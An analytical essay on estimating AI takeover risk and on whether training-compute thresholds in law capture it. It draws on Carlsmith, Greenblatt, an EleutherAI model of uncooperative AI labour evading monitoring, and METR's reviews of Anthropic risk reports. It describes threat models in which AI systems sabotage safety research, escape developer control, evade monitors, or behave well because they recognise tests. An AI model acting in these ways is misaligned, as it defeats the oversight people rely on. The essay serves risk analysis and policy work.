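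People will also give more capable AIs more work and more freedom. Humans now check much of what AIs produce, especially where mistakes would be serious, and rarely use AIs where the stakes are highest, mostly because the AIs aren't good enough. Once they are, companies will be able to get far more done by letting them run unsupervised on a huge scale.

More capable AIs are also better at gaining power. An AI might weaken a company's computer security or sabotage safety research while appearing to do its job, or it might escape the company's control. Greenblatt emphasises that escaping is not enough for a takeover, because the AI would still have to outcompete humanity.

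He gives rough estimates of the combined risk at three levels of capability:

| What the AIs can do | Risk, as a share of the badness of takeover |
|---|---|
| Make AI research 3 times as fast | 0.25% |
| Make AI research 10 times as fast | 5% |
| Automate AI research fully | 25% |

A figure of 5% means that the risks are about as bad as a 5% chance of takeover, so it can include lesser harms. Greenblatt assumes that the company takes precautions that are useful for other reasons but makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. A company that made such an effort should face less risk. He calls the numbers very uncertain and sensitive to the details of the systems. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before. If the two measures are comparable, that would put Anthropic below the lowest of these levels.

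The risk rises twentyfold between the first two levels. If it were the product of three factors (misalignment, use and power), each would only have to rise about 2.7-fold, since 2.7^3 ≈ 20. Moderate increases in all three can therefore produce a very large increase in risk.

The factors may rise at different times. Greenblatt expects the chance of serious misalignment to pass 5% well before the overall risk passes 3%, because AIs will still lack the ability and freedom to do much harm. He is less confident of this order if models continue to reason in text that people can read. In that case, serious misalignment might become plausible only once AIs are very capable and widely used.

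### An example with two levels of capability

Suppose the next generation of AI is equally likely to reach a lower or a higher level of capability. These are invented probabilities:

| | Lower capability | Higher capability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Takes over, if misaligned | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Misaligned and takes over | 2% | 42% | 22% |

A forecaster who multiplies the two averages gets 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The correct answer is 22%, the average of the two products. The averages hide the fact that misalignment is most common at the level where it is most dangerous. In general,

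average of X × Y = average of X × average of Y + covariance of X and Y

and here the covariance is six percentage points.

The chain rule still works if the forecaster conditions correctly. The chance of misalignment is 60% at the higher capability level and 20% at the lower one, so learning that a system is misaligned should raise the probability that it is at the higher level from 50% to 75%. The chance of takeover given misalignment is then 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 55%. Multiplying this by the 40% overall chance of misalignment gives a 22% chance of takeover.

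The error grows as compute affects more factors. Suppose the chance that companies give a system enough freedom to attempt a takeover is 30% at the lower compute level and 90% at the higher one. Multiplying the three averages gives 9.6%, half the correct answer of 19.2%. Huang and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their multiplied score for loss of control because they measure all three factors on the same model.

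Multiplying the averages can also give too high an answer. If more capable models understood people so much better that the misalignment rates were reversed, 60% at the lower level and 20% at the higher one, the correct answer would be 10%, but multiplying the averages would still give 16%. Compute therefore makes the product of the averages too low only if it moves the factors in the same direction. Greenblatt's mechanisms all move them in the same direction, but some failures become rarer with scale, and frightening capabilities might make companies more careful.

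By the same reasoning, evidence about compute can change more than one factor in Carlsmith's estimate. If he were certain of feasibility and changed nothing else, his estimate would rise only to 7.9%. But his first premise covers both a system that barely meets its requirements in 2069 and one that far exceeds them in 2030, and evidence of rapid growth in compute makes the second more likely. If that evidence also led him to raise alignment difficulty from 40% to 50%, trillion-dollar damage from 65% to 75% and disempowerment from 40% to 50%, the product would be 14%, with feasibility still certain.

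### Why people condition too little

People find it hard to imagine how much a surprise would change their minds. Yudkowsky observes that someone who only supposes that Trump has won four stages changes their mind much less than someone who has watched him do it. Kaufman defends multiplication but agrees that this is a real weakness and a reason to trust such predictions less.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post gives an example from Kaufman's estimate, which implied only about a 3% chance that a cryonics patient would be frozen successfully and stay frozen. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. That would also make it more likely that someone would develop the technology to revive people. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to consider such explanations for each of about 30 steps.

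Forecasters of takeover face the same difficulty. When they consider a company that has deployed a misaligned system, they may picture today's company and safeguards with only the model changed. But if a company has deployed such a system, its tests have probably failed, the system may be better at deception than anyone thought, and alignment may be harder in general. All of this makes the remaining safeguards less likely to work. Forecasters can more easily estimate the probabilities separately for several levels of capability and then average the results, because they can picture one kind of system at a time.

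### A model of competing AI workforces

*Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, replaces the chain of premises with a feedback loop. It models the labour that AI systems contribute to building their successors. Some of this labour is cooperative, meaning that it helps people oversee and correct future systems. The rest is uncooperative, meaning that it makes future systems harder to oversee and tends to make them uncooperative too.

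Cooperative AI and humans sometimes produce uncooperative AI by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative AI also reproduces itself and develops ways to evade monitoring, while people and cooperative AI develop better monitoring and fix the problems they find. In slightly simplified notation, the uncooperative share, q, changes as follows:

change in q = γ × (U ÷ F − q)

U = (1 − c) × (leakage + k × q)

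U is the new uncooperative labour, F is all new AI-building labour, and γ is the rate at which new systems replace old ones. c is the fraction of uncooperative labour that developers catch and fix, and k is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself relative to cooperative labour. The share rises whenever U ÷ F is greater than q.

EleutherAI starts with AI that is uncooperative 5% of the time, because developers observe misbehaviour at a rate of about 2.5% and may be missing half of it. It sets leakage at 6.2% of cooperative labour and k at 1, so neither side has an advantage in reproducing itself. Evading monitoring is twice as productive as improving it. With these inputs, once human labour has become negligible and monitoring and evasion have had time to adjust, the equations give:

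| Uncooperative share now | Leakage, as a share of AI labour | Caught and fixed | Uncooperative share of new labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.9% | 26% | 8% |
| 25% | 4.7% | 19% | 25% |
| 40% | 3.7% | 14% | 39% |

The uncooperative share of AI labour grows when it is at 5% and stays constant when it is at 25%. The 25% figure is EleutherAI's central result, and it is well above the 10% that the group treats as high-risk. It is a share of AI labour, not the probability of a takeover. When EleutherAI varied its inputs, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of the simulated futures.

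The balance is fragile because when 40% of labour is uncooperative, 39% of new labour is too, which barely lowers the share. David Johnston, who designed the model, notes in *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* that making uncooperative labour only 3–4% better at reproducing itself would lead to a full takeover. Either tripling monitoring effort or halving leakage would keep the share below 10%.

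Johnston gives the predictions little weight because nobody has good estimates of leakage or self-reproduction. The model assumes that all observed misbehaviour passes itself on, although almost none does today. If only a tenth did, the uncooperative share of AI would settle at around 1.5%. The model also assumes that nobody changes policy when misbehaviour rises. EleutherAI considers the model unreliable once uncooperative AI is no longer a small minority.

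The simulations can still help people interpret evidence. If observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI contributes as much labour as humans do, the chance of staying below 10% rises from 35% to 60%, and if it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. Falling misbehaviour is therefore encouraging, but every simulated future that turns out well looks almost the same as one that turns out badly.

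Compute enters this model through the growth of AI labour. EleutherAI estimates that compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency grows 10- to 15-fold a year, doubling every three to four months. AI companies' revenue doubles about every seven months, and the group takes five months as its central estimate for AI labour. Known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months, so developers currently fix problems slightly faster than AI labour doubles. If labour doubled every three and a half months and fixes did not speed up, developers would fall behind, which in this model leads to full takeover. If fixes sped up in proportion, the same events would happen sooner. The model depends on growth in the industry's total compute, not directly on the size of any one training run.

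The model also still has part of the problem of correlated factors, because EleutherAI draws leakage, self-reproduction and the advantage of evasion independently in its simulations. If greater capability raises all three, there should be more futures in which all three go badly, or all three go well, than the simulations contain.

### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Engineers have other ways to represent how several causes combine. A fault tree starts from a disaster, such as a damaged reactor core, and works backwards to its possible causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one is enough. An event tree starts from an initial failure and follows each possible success or failure afterwards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors.

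Carlsmith's estimate resembles one path through an event tree. A fault tree could include the paths he leaves out by placing deployment, escape from a laboratory and theft of a model's weights under one OR gate. But the probabilities multiplied at an AND gate must be conditional, like those of Carlsmith's premises. A more capable system may be better at both escaping and avoiding detection, so the tree would need to account for capability as a common cause. Jackson and colleagues write that these methods work best when engineers can list the possible failures in advance, which is hard for general-purpose AI.

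*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) combines scenarios of this kind with data on AI systems. It splits each scenario into how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm results. Experts estimate how these numbers change with a model's score on a relevant test, and a computer then draws values from the experts' ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the overall risk. If one test score affects several steps, their chances of success can rise together. Training compute could be another indicator, but tests measure the relevant abilities more directly. The researchers have mainly applied the method to cyberattacks, where they can count attackers and attempts. They intend it to cover loss of control too, but there are no comparable records of attempted takeovers.

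A Bayesian network handles common causes more directly. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. The example with two levels of capability is a small network, with arrows from capability to misalignment and from both of them to takeover. Evidence about any part changes the probabilities elsewhere. In the example, learning that the system was misaligned raised the probability of high capability from 50% to 75%.

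Such networks become hard to fill in as causes are added. An effect with six yes-or-no causes needs 64 probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give well-calibrated ones. Their workshop of 22 specialists produced a list of open questions but no agreed method. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must nevertheless model systemic risk with "state of the art" methods, which the code does not define.

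Training compute would naturally enter a network as a cause of capability. Suppose a large training run has an 80% chance of producing the more capable kind of system in the example, and a small run has a 20% chance. The risk of takeover is then 34% for the large run (0.8 × 42% + 0.2 × 2%) and 10% for the small one (0.2 × 42% + 0.8 × 2%). But if tests established that a system was the less capable kind, its risk would be 2% whichever run had produced it. The size of the run would then matter only if it separately affected another factor, for example by making the system's reasoning harder to monitor in ways the tests had missed.

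## How much of the risk does a compute trigger capture?

A compute trigger at 10^26 operations probably covers most of the near-term risk of AI takeover, because the abilities needed for a takeover are likely to appear first in the largest training runs. However, it does a poor job of identifying which models above that threshold are dangerous. Even supporters of compute thresholds recommend them only as a first filter, followed by closer tests.

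### Coverage and discrimination

Coverage is the share of total takeover risk that comes from models above a trigger, and discrimination is how well a measure separates dangerous models from harmless ones. A trigger can have high coverage and still discriminate poorly. Suppose 40 of 1,000 AI models are above the trigger. Ten of those 40 are capable enough to be dangerous, and so is one of the 960 below it. If those 11 models carry equal risk and the rest carry none, coverage is 10/11, or about 91%. But 30 of the 40 models above the trigger are harmless, and regulators can't use the trigger to tell them from the ten dangerous ones.

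The trigger still saves a lot of work, because regulators can find ten of the 11 dangerous models by examining only the 40 above the line, or 4% of the total. A model above the line has a 25% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1.1% for a model picked at random from all 1,000 and 0.1% for one below the line. To tell which of the 40 are dangerous, regulators need other evidence, such as tests of what each model can do. Ranking the 40 by training compute would help little, because compute is a weak predictor of capability among models that leading companies train at around the same time.

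Moving the line usually improves coverage or discrimination at the expense of the other. In this table, the middle row is the example above and the other two rows are equally invented:

| Line | Models above it | Dangerous models above it | Coverage | Share of covered models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 11 | 100% | 5.5% |
| Middle | 40 | 10 | 91% | 25% |
| High | 12 | 6 | 55% | 50% |

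Coverage also depends on how the risk is spread across models. If anybody can download and modify the small dangerous model, it might carry ten times as much risk as each of the others, and coverage at the middle line would fall to 50%. If each of the ten large models instead carries ten times as much risk as the small one, coverage rises to 99%. The second case seems more realistic for takeover, because a system would have to overcome governments, companies and other AI systems, and the strongest systems have the best chance of doing so. The first case may be more realistic for misuse, where one person with a moderately capable model could do a lot of harm.

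So far, "dangerous" has meant only that a model is capable enough. Suppose each of the 11 capable models also has a 20% chance of being misaligned, whatever its size. Coverage is still 91%, because the risk from every model has fallen by the same proportion. But a model above the line now has only a 5% chance of being both capable and misaligned. A trigger can therefore have high coverage even if compute doesn't predict misalignment, as long as nearly all capable models are large.

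Coverage sets an upper limit on how much a law can reduce the risk through the models it regulates, but the actual reduction depends on what the law requires. If its duties make each covered model 30% less risky, a trigger with 91% coverage reduces the total risk by 27%. If developers only have to publish documents that change nobody's behaviour, the reduction is zero.

### What capability leaves open

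Carlsmith's numbers give a rough idea of how much uncertainty would remain if compute settled the question of capability completely. Certainty about feasibility raises his estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%. Certainty that developers also have strong incentives to build APS systems raises it to 9.9%, because

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

The other four premises would be as uncertain as before.

Logarithms show how much each premise contributes to the fall from certainty to the final estimate, P:

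share of premise i = log pᵢ ÷ log P

The lower a premise's probability, the larger its share, and a premise at 100% has no share. This calculation divides up a single estimate, whereas the earlier one used reviewers' answers to explain why people disagree. The table applies the new calculation to three sets of probabilities from earlier sections.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters' medians (2023) | Kokotajlo |
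|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 15% | 4% | 31% |
| Incentives | 8% | 2% | 13% |
| Alignment difficulty | 31% | 9% | 35% |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 15% | 22% | 13% |
| Disempowerment | 31% | 49% | 6% |
| Existential catastrophe | 2% | 15% | 2% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% |

Feasibility accounts for about 15% of the fall in Carlsmith's estimate, while alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for about 31% each. The superforecasters thought feasibility likely and disempowerment very unlikely, so learning more about capability would hardly change the product of their probabilities. Kokotajlo expects most of the later steps to go badly, so feasibility accounts for nearly a third of his remaining doubt. A measure of capability is therefore most informative to people who already think capable systems would probably lead to disaster.

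These shares depend on how the forecaster divides the steps. In Carlsmith's three-premise version, feasibility has 14%, alignment difficulty 34% and disempowerment 52%. Feasibility's share hardly changes because it has the same probability in both versions, and the premises multiply to a similar overall probability. Disempowerment's share grows because that premise now includes the damage that comes before disempowerment and the judgement that the outcome is a catastrophe. If a forecaster split feasibility into several steps, such as enough chips, enough data and good enough algorithms, each step would have a smaller share.

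Training compute is also only partial evidence about feasibility. If evidence about training runs raised Carlsmith's probability of feasibility from 65% to 80%, his final estimate would rise to only 6.3%. Larger training runs could also change his probabilities for other premises, which would make the total effect larger than the effect through feasibility alone.

More basically, Carlsmith's premises describe the world up to 2070, while a trigger applies to one model at a time. When a developer passes 10^26 operations, it confirms that such a run is affordable, which everyone knew after the first company did it. The new model may fall far short of an APS system while another company builds one. So 7.9% and 9.9% are not estimates of the risk from a model that passes the threshold. We can conclude from them only that, on Carlsmith's numbers, most of the uncertainty would remain even if we could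 measure capability perfectly.

### How many models are above the lines?

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, the newest from mid-2025, and it could not rule out another 22. Only two of the 33 have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. The Claude Opus 4 estimate is speculative, with a probable range that starts at 5 × 10^25, so the true number above 10^26 in mid-2025 may have been one. It may also have been more than two, because Epoch gives no figure for eight of the 33. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so the numbers above 10^25 and 10^26 must both have grown.

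Three of the 33 models, OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google DeepMind's Veo, generate video. They probably took as much computation to train as some of the leading language models of their time, but a video generator is very unlikely to plan a takeover. The European threshold applies only to general-purpose models, and it is unclear whether these three count.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is above or below a compute threshold. When a developer discloses a model's parameter count and the amount of training data, Epoch can calculate the compute directly. Otherwise, it often estimates compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch checked this method on models whose training compute it knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. The method put the language model Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold, but the correct figure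 was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

Estimates for GPT-4.5 differ even more. Epoch's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 operations, while Mertens and colleagues used about 4 × 10^27, roughly sixty times as many. The first figure is below the American threshold and the second is far above it. Compute estimates based on test scores also can't help predict capability, because they were inferred from it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes. This makes public counts less reliable, but a law could still work because developers can calculate their own training compute. Heim and Koessler point out that compute providers could check those figures without learning the model's details.

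Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each line by the end of 2028:

| Line | April 2025 | End of 2028 (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

They projected the total compute developers would use for AI, with a median growth rate of about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and running models. They divided the training share among models of different sizes in the same pattern as in 2017–2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest run took about 90% of all training compute.

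The result is sensitive to the share of total training compute that goes into the largest run, which Kumar and Manning varied from 5% to 50%. If one company uses half of the world's training compute on one model, at most one other company can match it, but if the largest run takes 5%, up to twenty companies could train a similar model.

Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models that leaves out many smaller ones, which tends to make their forecasts too low. But Stanford HAI found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, and that the computing power behind such models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. That growth is slower than the forecast's median assumption, although the two rates may not measure exactly the same thing.

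These figures are also not forecasts of how many models each law will regulate. Kumar and Manning note that neither Europe nor the United States would apply its rules to a model that a Chinese company trains and offers only in China. That model's risk still belongs in the total, because the consequences would reach other countries if it tried to take control. Companies may also have to count heavily modified versions of existing models, which would raise the number.

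As more models cross the compute threshold, it becomes harder to identify the riskiest ones. By the end of 2028, newer systems will have overtaken most of the 81 models in the median forecast for 10^26 FLOP. If most of the takeover risk comes from the strongest ten, regulators will have to pick those out from the other 71.

### How long does a line last?

Legislators could keep the number of models covered each year steady by setting the compute threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028. The number of models above a fixed threshold would grow faster each year.

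If the largest training run keeps growing, a relative line stops covering all models with a dangerous ability sooner than a fixed line that starts at the same level. Suppose the ability first appears in a record run of 10^27 operations, and better algorithms cut the compute it requires fourfold each year. A fixed line at 10^26 would cover every model with that ability for about 20 months, after which a developer could train one using less compute than the line. A relative line set at a tenth of the record would also start at 10^26. But if the largest run grows fourfold a year, the line rises while the requirement falls, and they meet after only ten months, at about 3 × 10^26.

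Whether this matters depends on why the ability is dangerous. A model that can help make a pathogen can still do so after better models appear, although society may have improved its defences by then. For takeover, a system's strength relative to its rivals may matter more. A system that would have been formidable in 2026 might have little chance against the defences and AI systems of 2030. The case for a relative threshold is therefore stronger for someone who expects stronger, aligned systems to hold misaligned ones in check than for someone who doubts that the strongest systems will be aligned.

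Heim and Koessler give more efficient algorithms as a reason to lower a compute threshold, and cheaper computing as a reason to raise it, because smaller companies will otherwise face rules designed for rich ones. They also say regulators should raise the threshold if the models just above it turn out to pose little risk. The federal bill allows only upward changes, so officials could not lower the threshold if dangerous models appeared below it.

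### Is a crude filter worth having?

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, yet they consider it the best first filter. A developer can estimate a training run's compute before the run starts, at little cost. Reducing the compute to avoid the rules usually makes the model worse. Training compute also tracks how much the developer spends on computing, so the duties fall mainly on organisations that can afford them. Better proxies, such as capability tests and direct estimates of risk, are much harder to obtain and usually require a finished model.

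The argument from timing is especially strong for takeover, because a system could break out during training, before a law that depends on a capability test takes effect. A law triggered by compute can require security measures from the first day of training. Heim and Koessler accept such precautions as long as regulators can remove them if they prove unnecessary, but they want the lasting requirements to depend on evaluation results.

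Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends a similar two-stage system. Written after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, questioned compute thresholds, the essay concerns what it calls anticipated risks, which come from abilities that models do not yet have but may soon develop. It proposes setting the threshold just above the training compute of existing models, testing every model that crosses it and restricting only those that fail. If the new models prove safe, regulators can raise the threshold and wait for the next generation.

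According to the essay, without a threshold regulators would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which would ruin start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations. In the example with 1,000 models, testing those below the threshold would take 960 more evaluations and find one additional dangerous model. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, can often be applied only after a model is released.

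This approach works better for capabilities than for dispositions. If a well-designed test shows that a model cannot break into computers, that is fairly good evidence that it is safe in that respect. Good behaviour in a test of honesty is weaker evidence, because the model may have recognised the test. A regulator who raises the compute threshold because a whole generation of models behaved well could be removing supervision from models that would behave badly given a better opportunity.

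The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made one of the best-known cases against compute thresholds in 2024. According to Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk changes over time and that more compute does not always bring more risk. She also argues that thresholds do not account for how people use a model after training. Heim and Koessler reply that this criticism does not distinguish carefully enough between the purposes a threshold might serve. They agree that a threshold alone should not determine what safety measures a model needs.

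Both sides can be largely right. Compute varies so enormously across the industry that even an unreliable relationship may be good enough to pick out 40 models from 1,000, though not to rank those 40. Hooker's point about instability is more damaging, because algorithmic progress could reduce the coverage of any fixed threshold.

A group of academics whom Newsom asked for advice took a middle position. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe thresholds as often imperfect but necessary. Risk usually rises gradually, but a threshold divides models into two groups, so runs of 9.9 × 10^25 and 1.01 × 10^26 operations are treated differently although they are almost the same size. Legislators accept this in banking, where American law treats a bank with $250 billion in assets as systemically important and subjects it to closer supervision,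 although a slightly smaller bank is hardly safer.

Bommasani and colleagues discuss training compute alongside other possible measures, including a company's number of employees and a model's number of users. They advise legislators to decide what a rule is for before choosing a measure, and to allow for replacing the measure as well as updating the threshold. The number of employees is almost useless for judging takeover risk. The number of users is more relevant, because a widely used system has more opportunities to gain power, but a rule based on it would miss a model that a company uses only for its own research.

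Adding a second measure can lower or raise coverage, depending on how the law combines it with compute. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that exceed both a compute line and a revenue line. If two of the ten large dangerous models in the example came from companies with too little revenue, coverage under such a rule would fall from 91% to 73%. According to Transformer, some versions of SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute line. Such a rule could raise coverage to 100%, but only if somebody noticed how capable the small model was.

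### Capability from inference

Ansari considers training thresholds useful for an initial screening but insufficient, and cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a threshold:

- fine-tune a smaller model that someone has already trained
- reuse components of existing models
- expand an existing model
- use far more inference compute than usual

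The last of these needs no extra training. In Ansari's example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer or make many attempts. A trigger at 10^25 or 10^26 would miss the model trained with 10^24.

How serious this is for takeover depends partly on how much compute the smaller model needs to run. Suppose it has a tenth as many parameters as the larger model and was trained on a tenth as much data, which together account for the hundredfold difference in training compute. It then needs a tenth as much compute to generate each token. If it has to generate 100 times as many tokens to complete a task, the task takes ten times as much compute as it would with the larger model, so the same chips can do only a tenth as much work. That would be a serious handicap for a system competing with human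 institutions and with larger models on similar hardware, though it would hardly matter to a criminal who wants one task done.

A company can avoid the handicap of using a model below the training-compute threshold by applying extra inference compute to a model above it. Inference compute therefore weakens the ability of training compute to distinguish riskier covered models from less risky ones, at least as much as it reduces the share of risk that the threshold captures.

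The revoked Executive Order 14110 contained a second kind of compute threshold that was closer to this part of the problem. Heim and Koessler explain that it required reports on computing clusters above a certain number of operations per second, whether their owners used them to train models or to run them. Such reports would not reveal a system's objectives either, but a government could use them to find where a misaligned system could run many copies of itself. The laws that now use training compute would not provide this information.

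### Reassurance that depends on weakness

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments illustrate why the second stage of a two-stage system matters. In October 2025, METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but disagreed with part of the company's argument. It thought Opus 4 could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, partly because earlier models had not caused such problems and partly because Opus 4's capabilities were limited.

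A May 2026 review followed the same pattern on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) accepted that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have rejected this conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few participants, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because later tests, and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do such research.

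The most important case for takeover risk is METR's October review of an argument Anthropic made in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout their behaviour was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from other kinds of misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave low risk as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

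This kind of reassurance does not last. Consider two models, each with a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is the product of the first two columns:

| | Strong enough to cause a catastrophe | Misaligned and able to get past safeguards, if strong enough | Risk now | Risk if certainly strong enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 1% | 20% | 0.2% | 20% |
| Well-aligned model | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

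The numbers are invented, but going by METR's judgement, Anthropic's models are closer to the first row. As capability grows, the risk in that row can rise a hundredfold without any change in alignment or safeguards, while the risk in the second row can only double. METR later found that Anthropic's July models may have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research, which suggests that the margin is shrinking.

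The October review was also a limited check on the company, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, though it made no redactions and they did not change their conclusions. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR expects different terms in future, since Anthropic has announced broader access for independent evaluators.

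A company's response to a bad assessment may also be optional. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a criticism by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic has abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

A compute trigger can ensure that assessments like these take place, but it doesn't show when their conclusions stop being true. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its own analysis that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations might be too weak to be dangerous while its successor, trained with 8 × 10^26, is strong enough to be, yet both would exceed every compute threshold now in law. The developer would have to report on the new model, but only a good evaluation would reveal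 that the main reason for considering its predecessor safe no longer applied.
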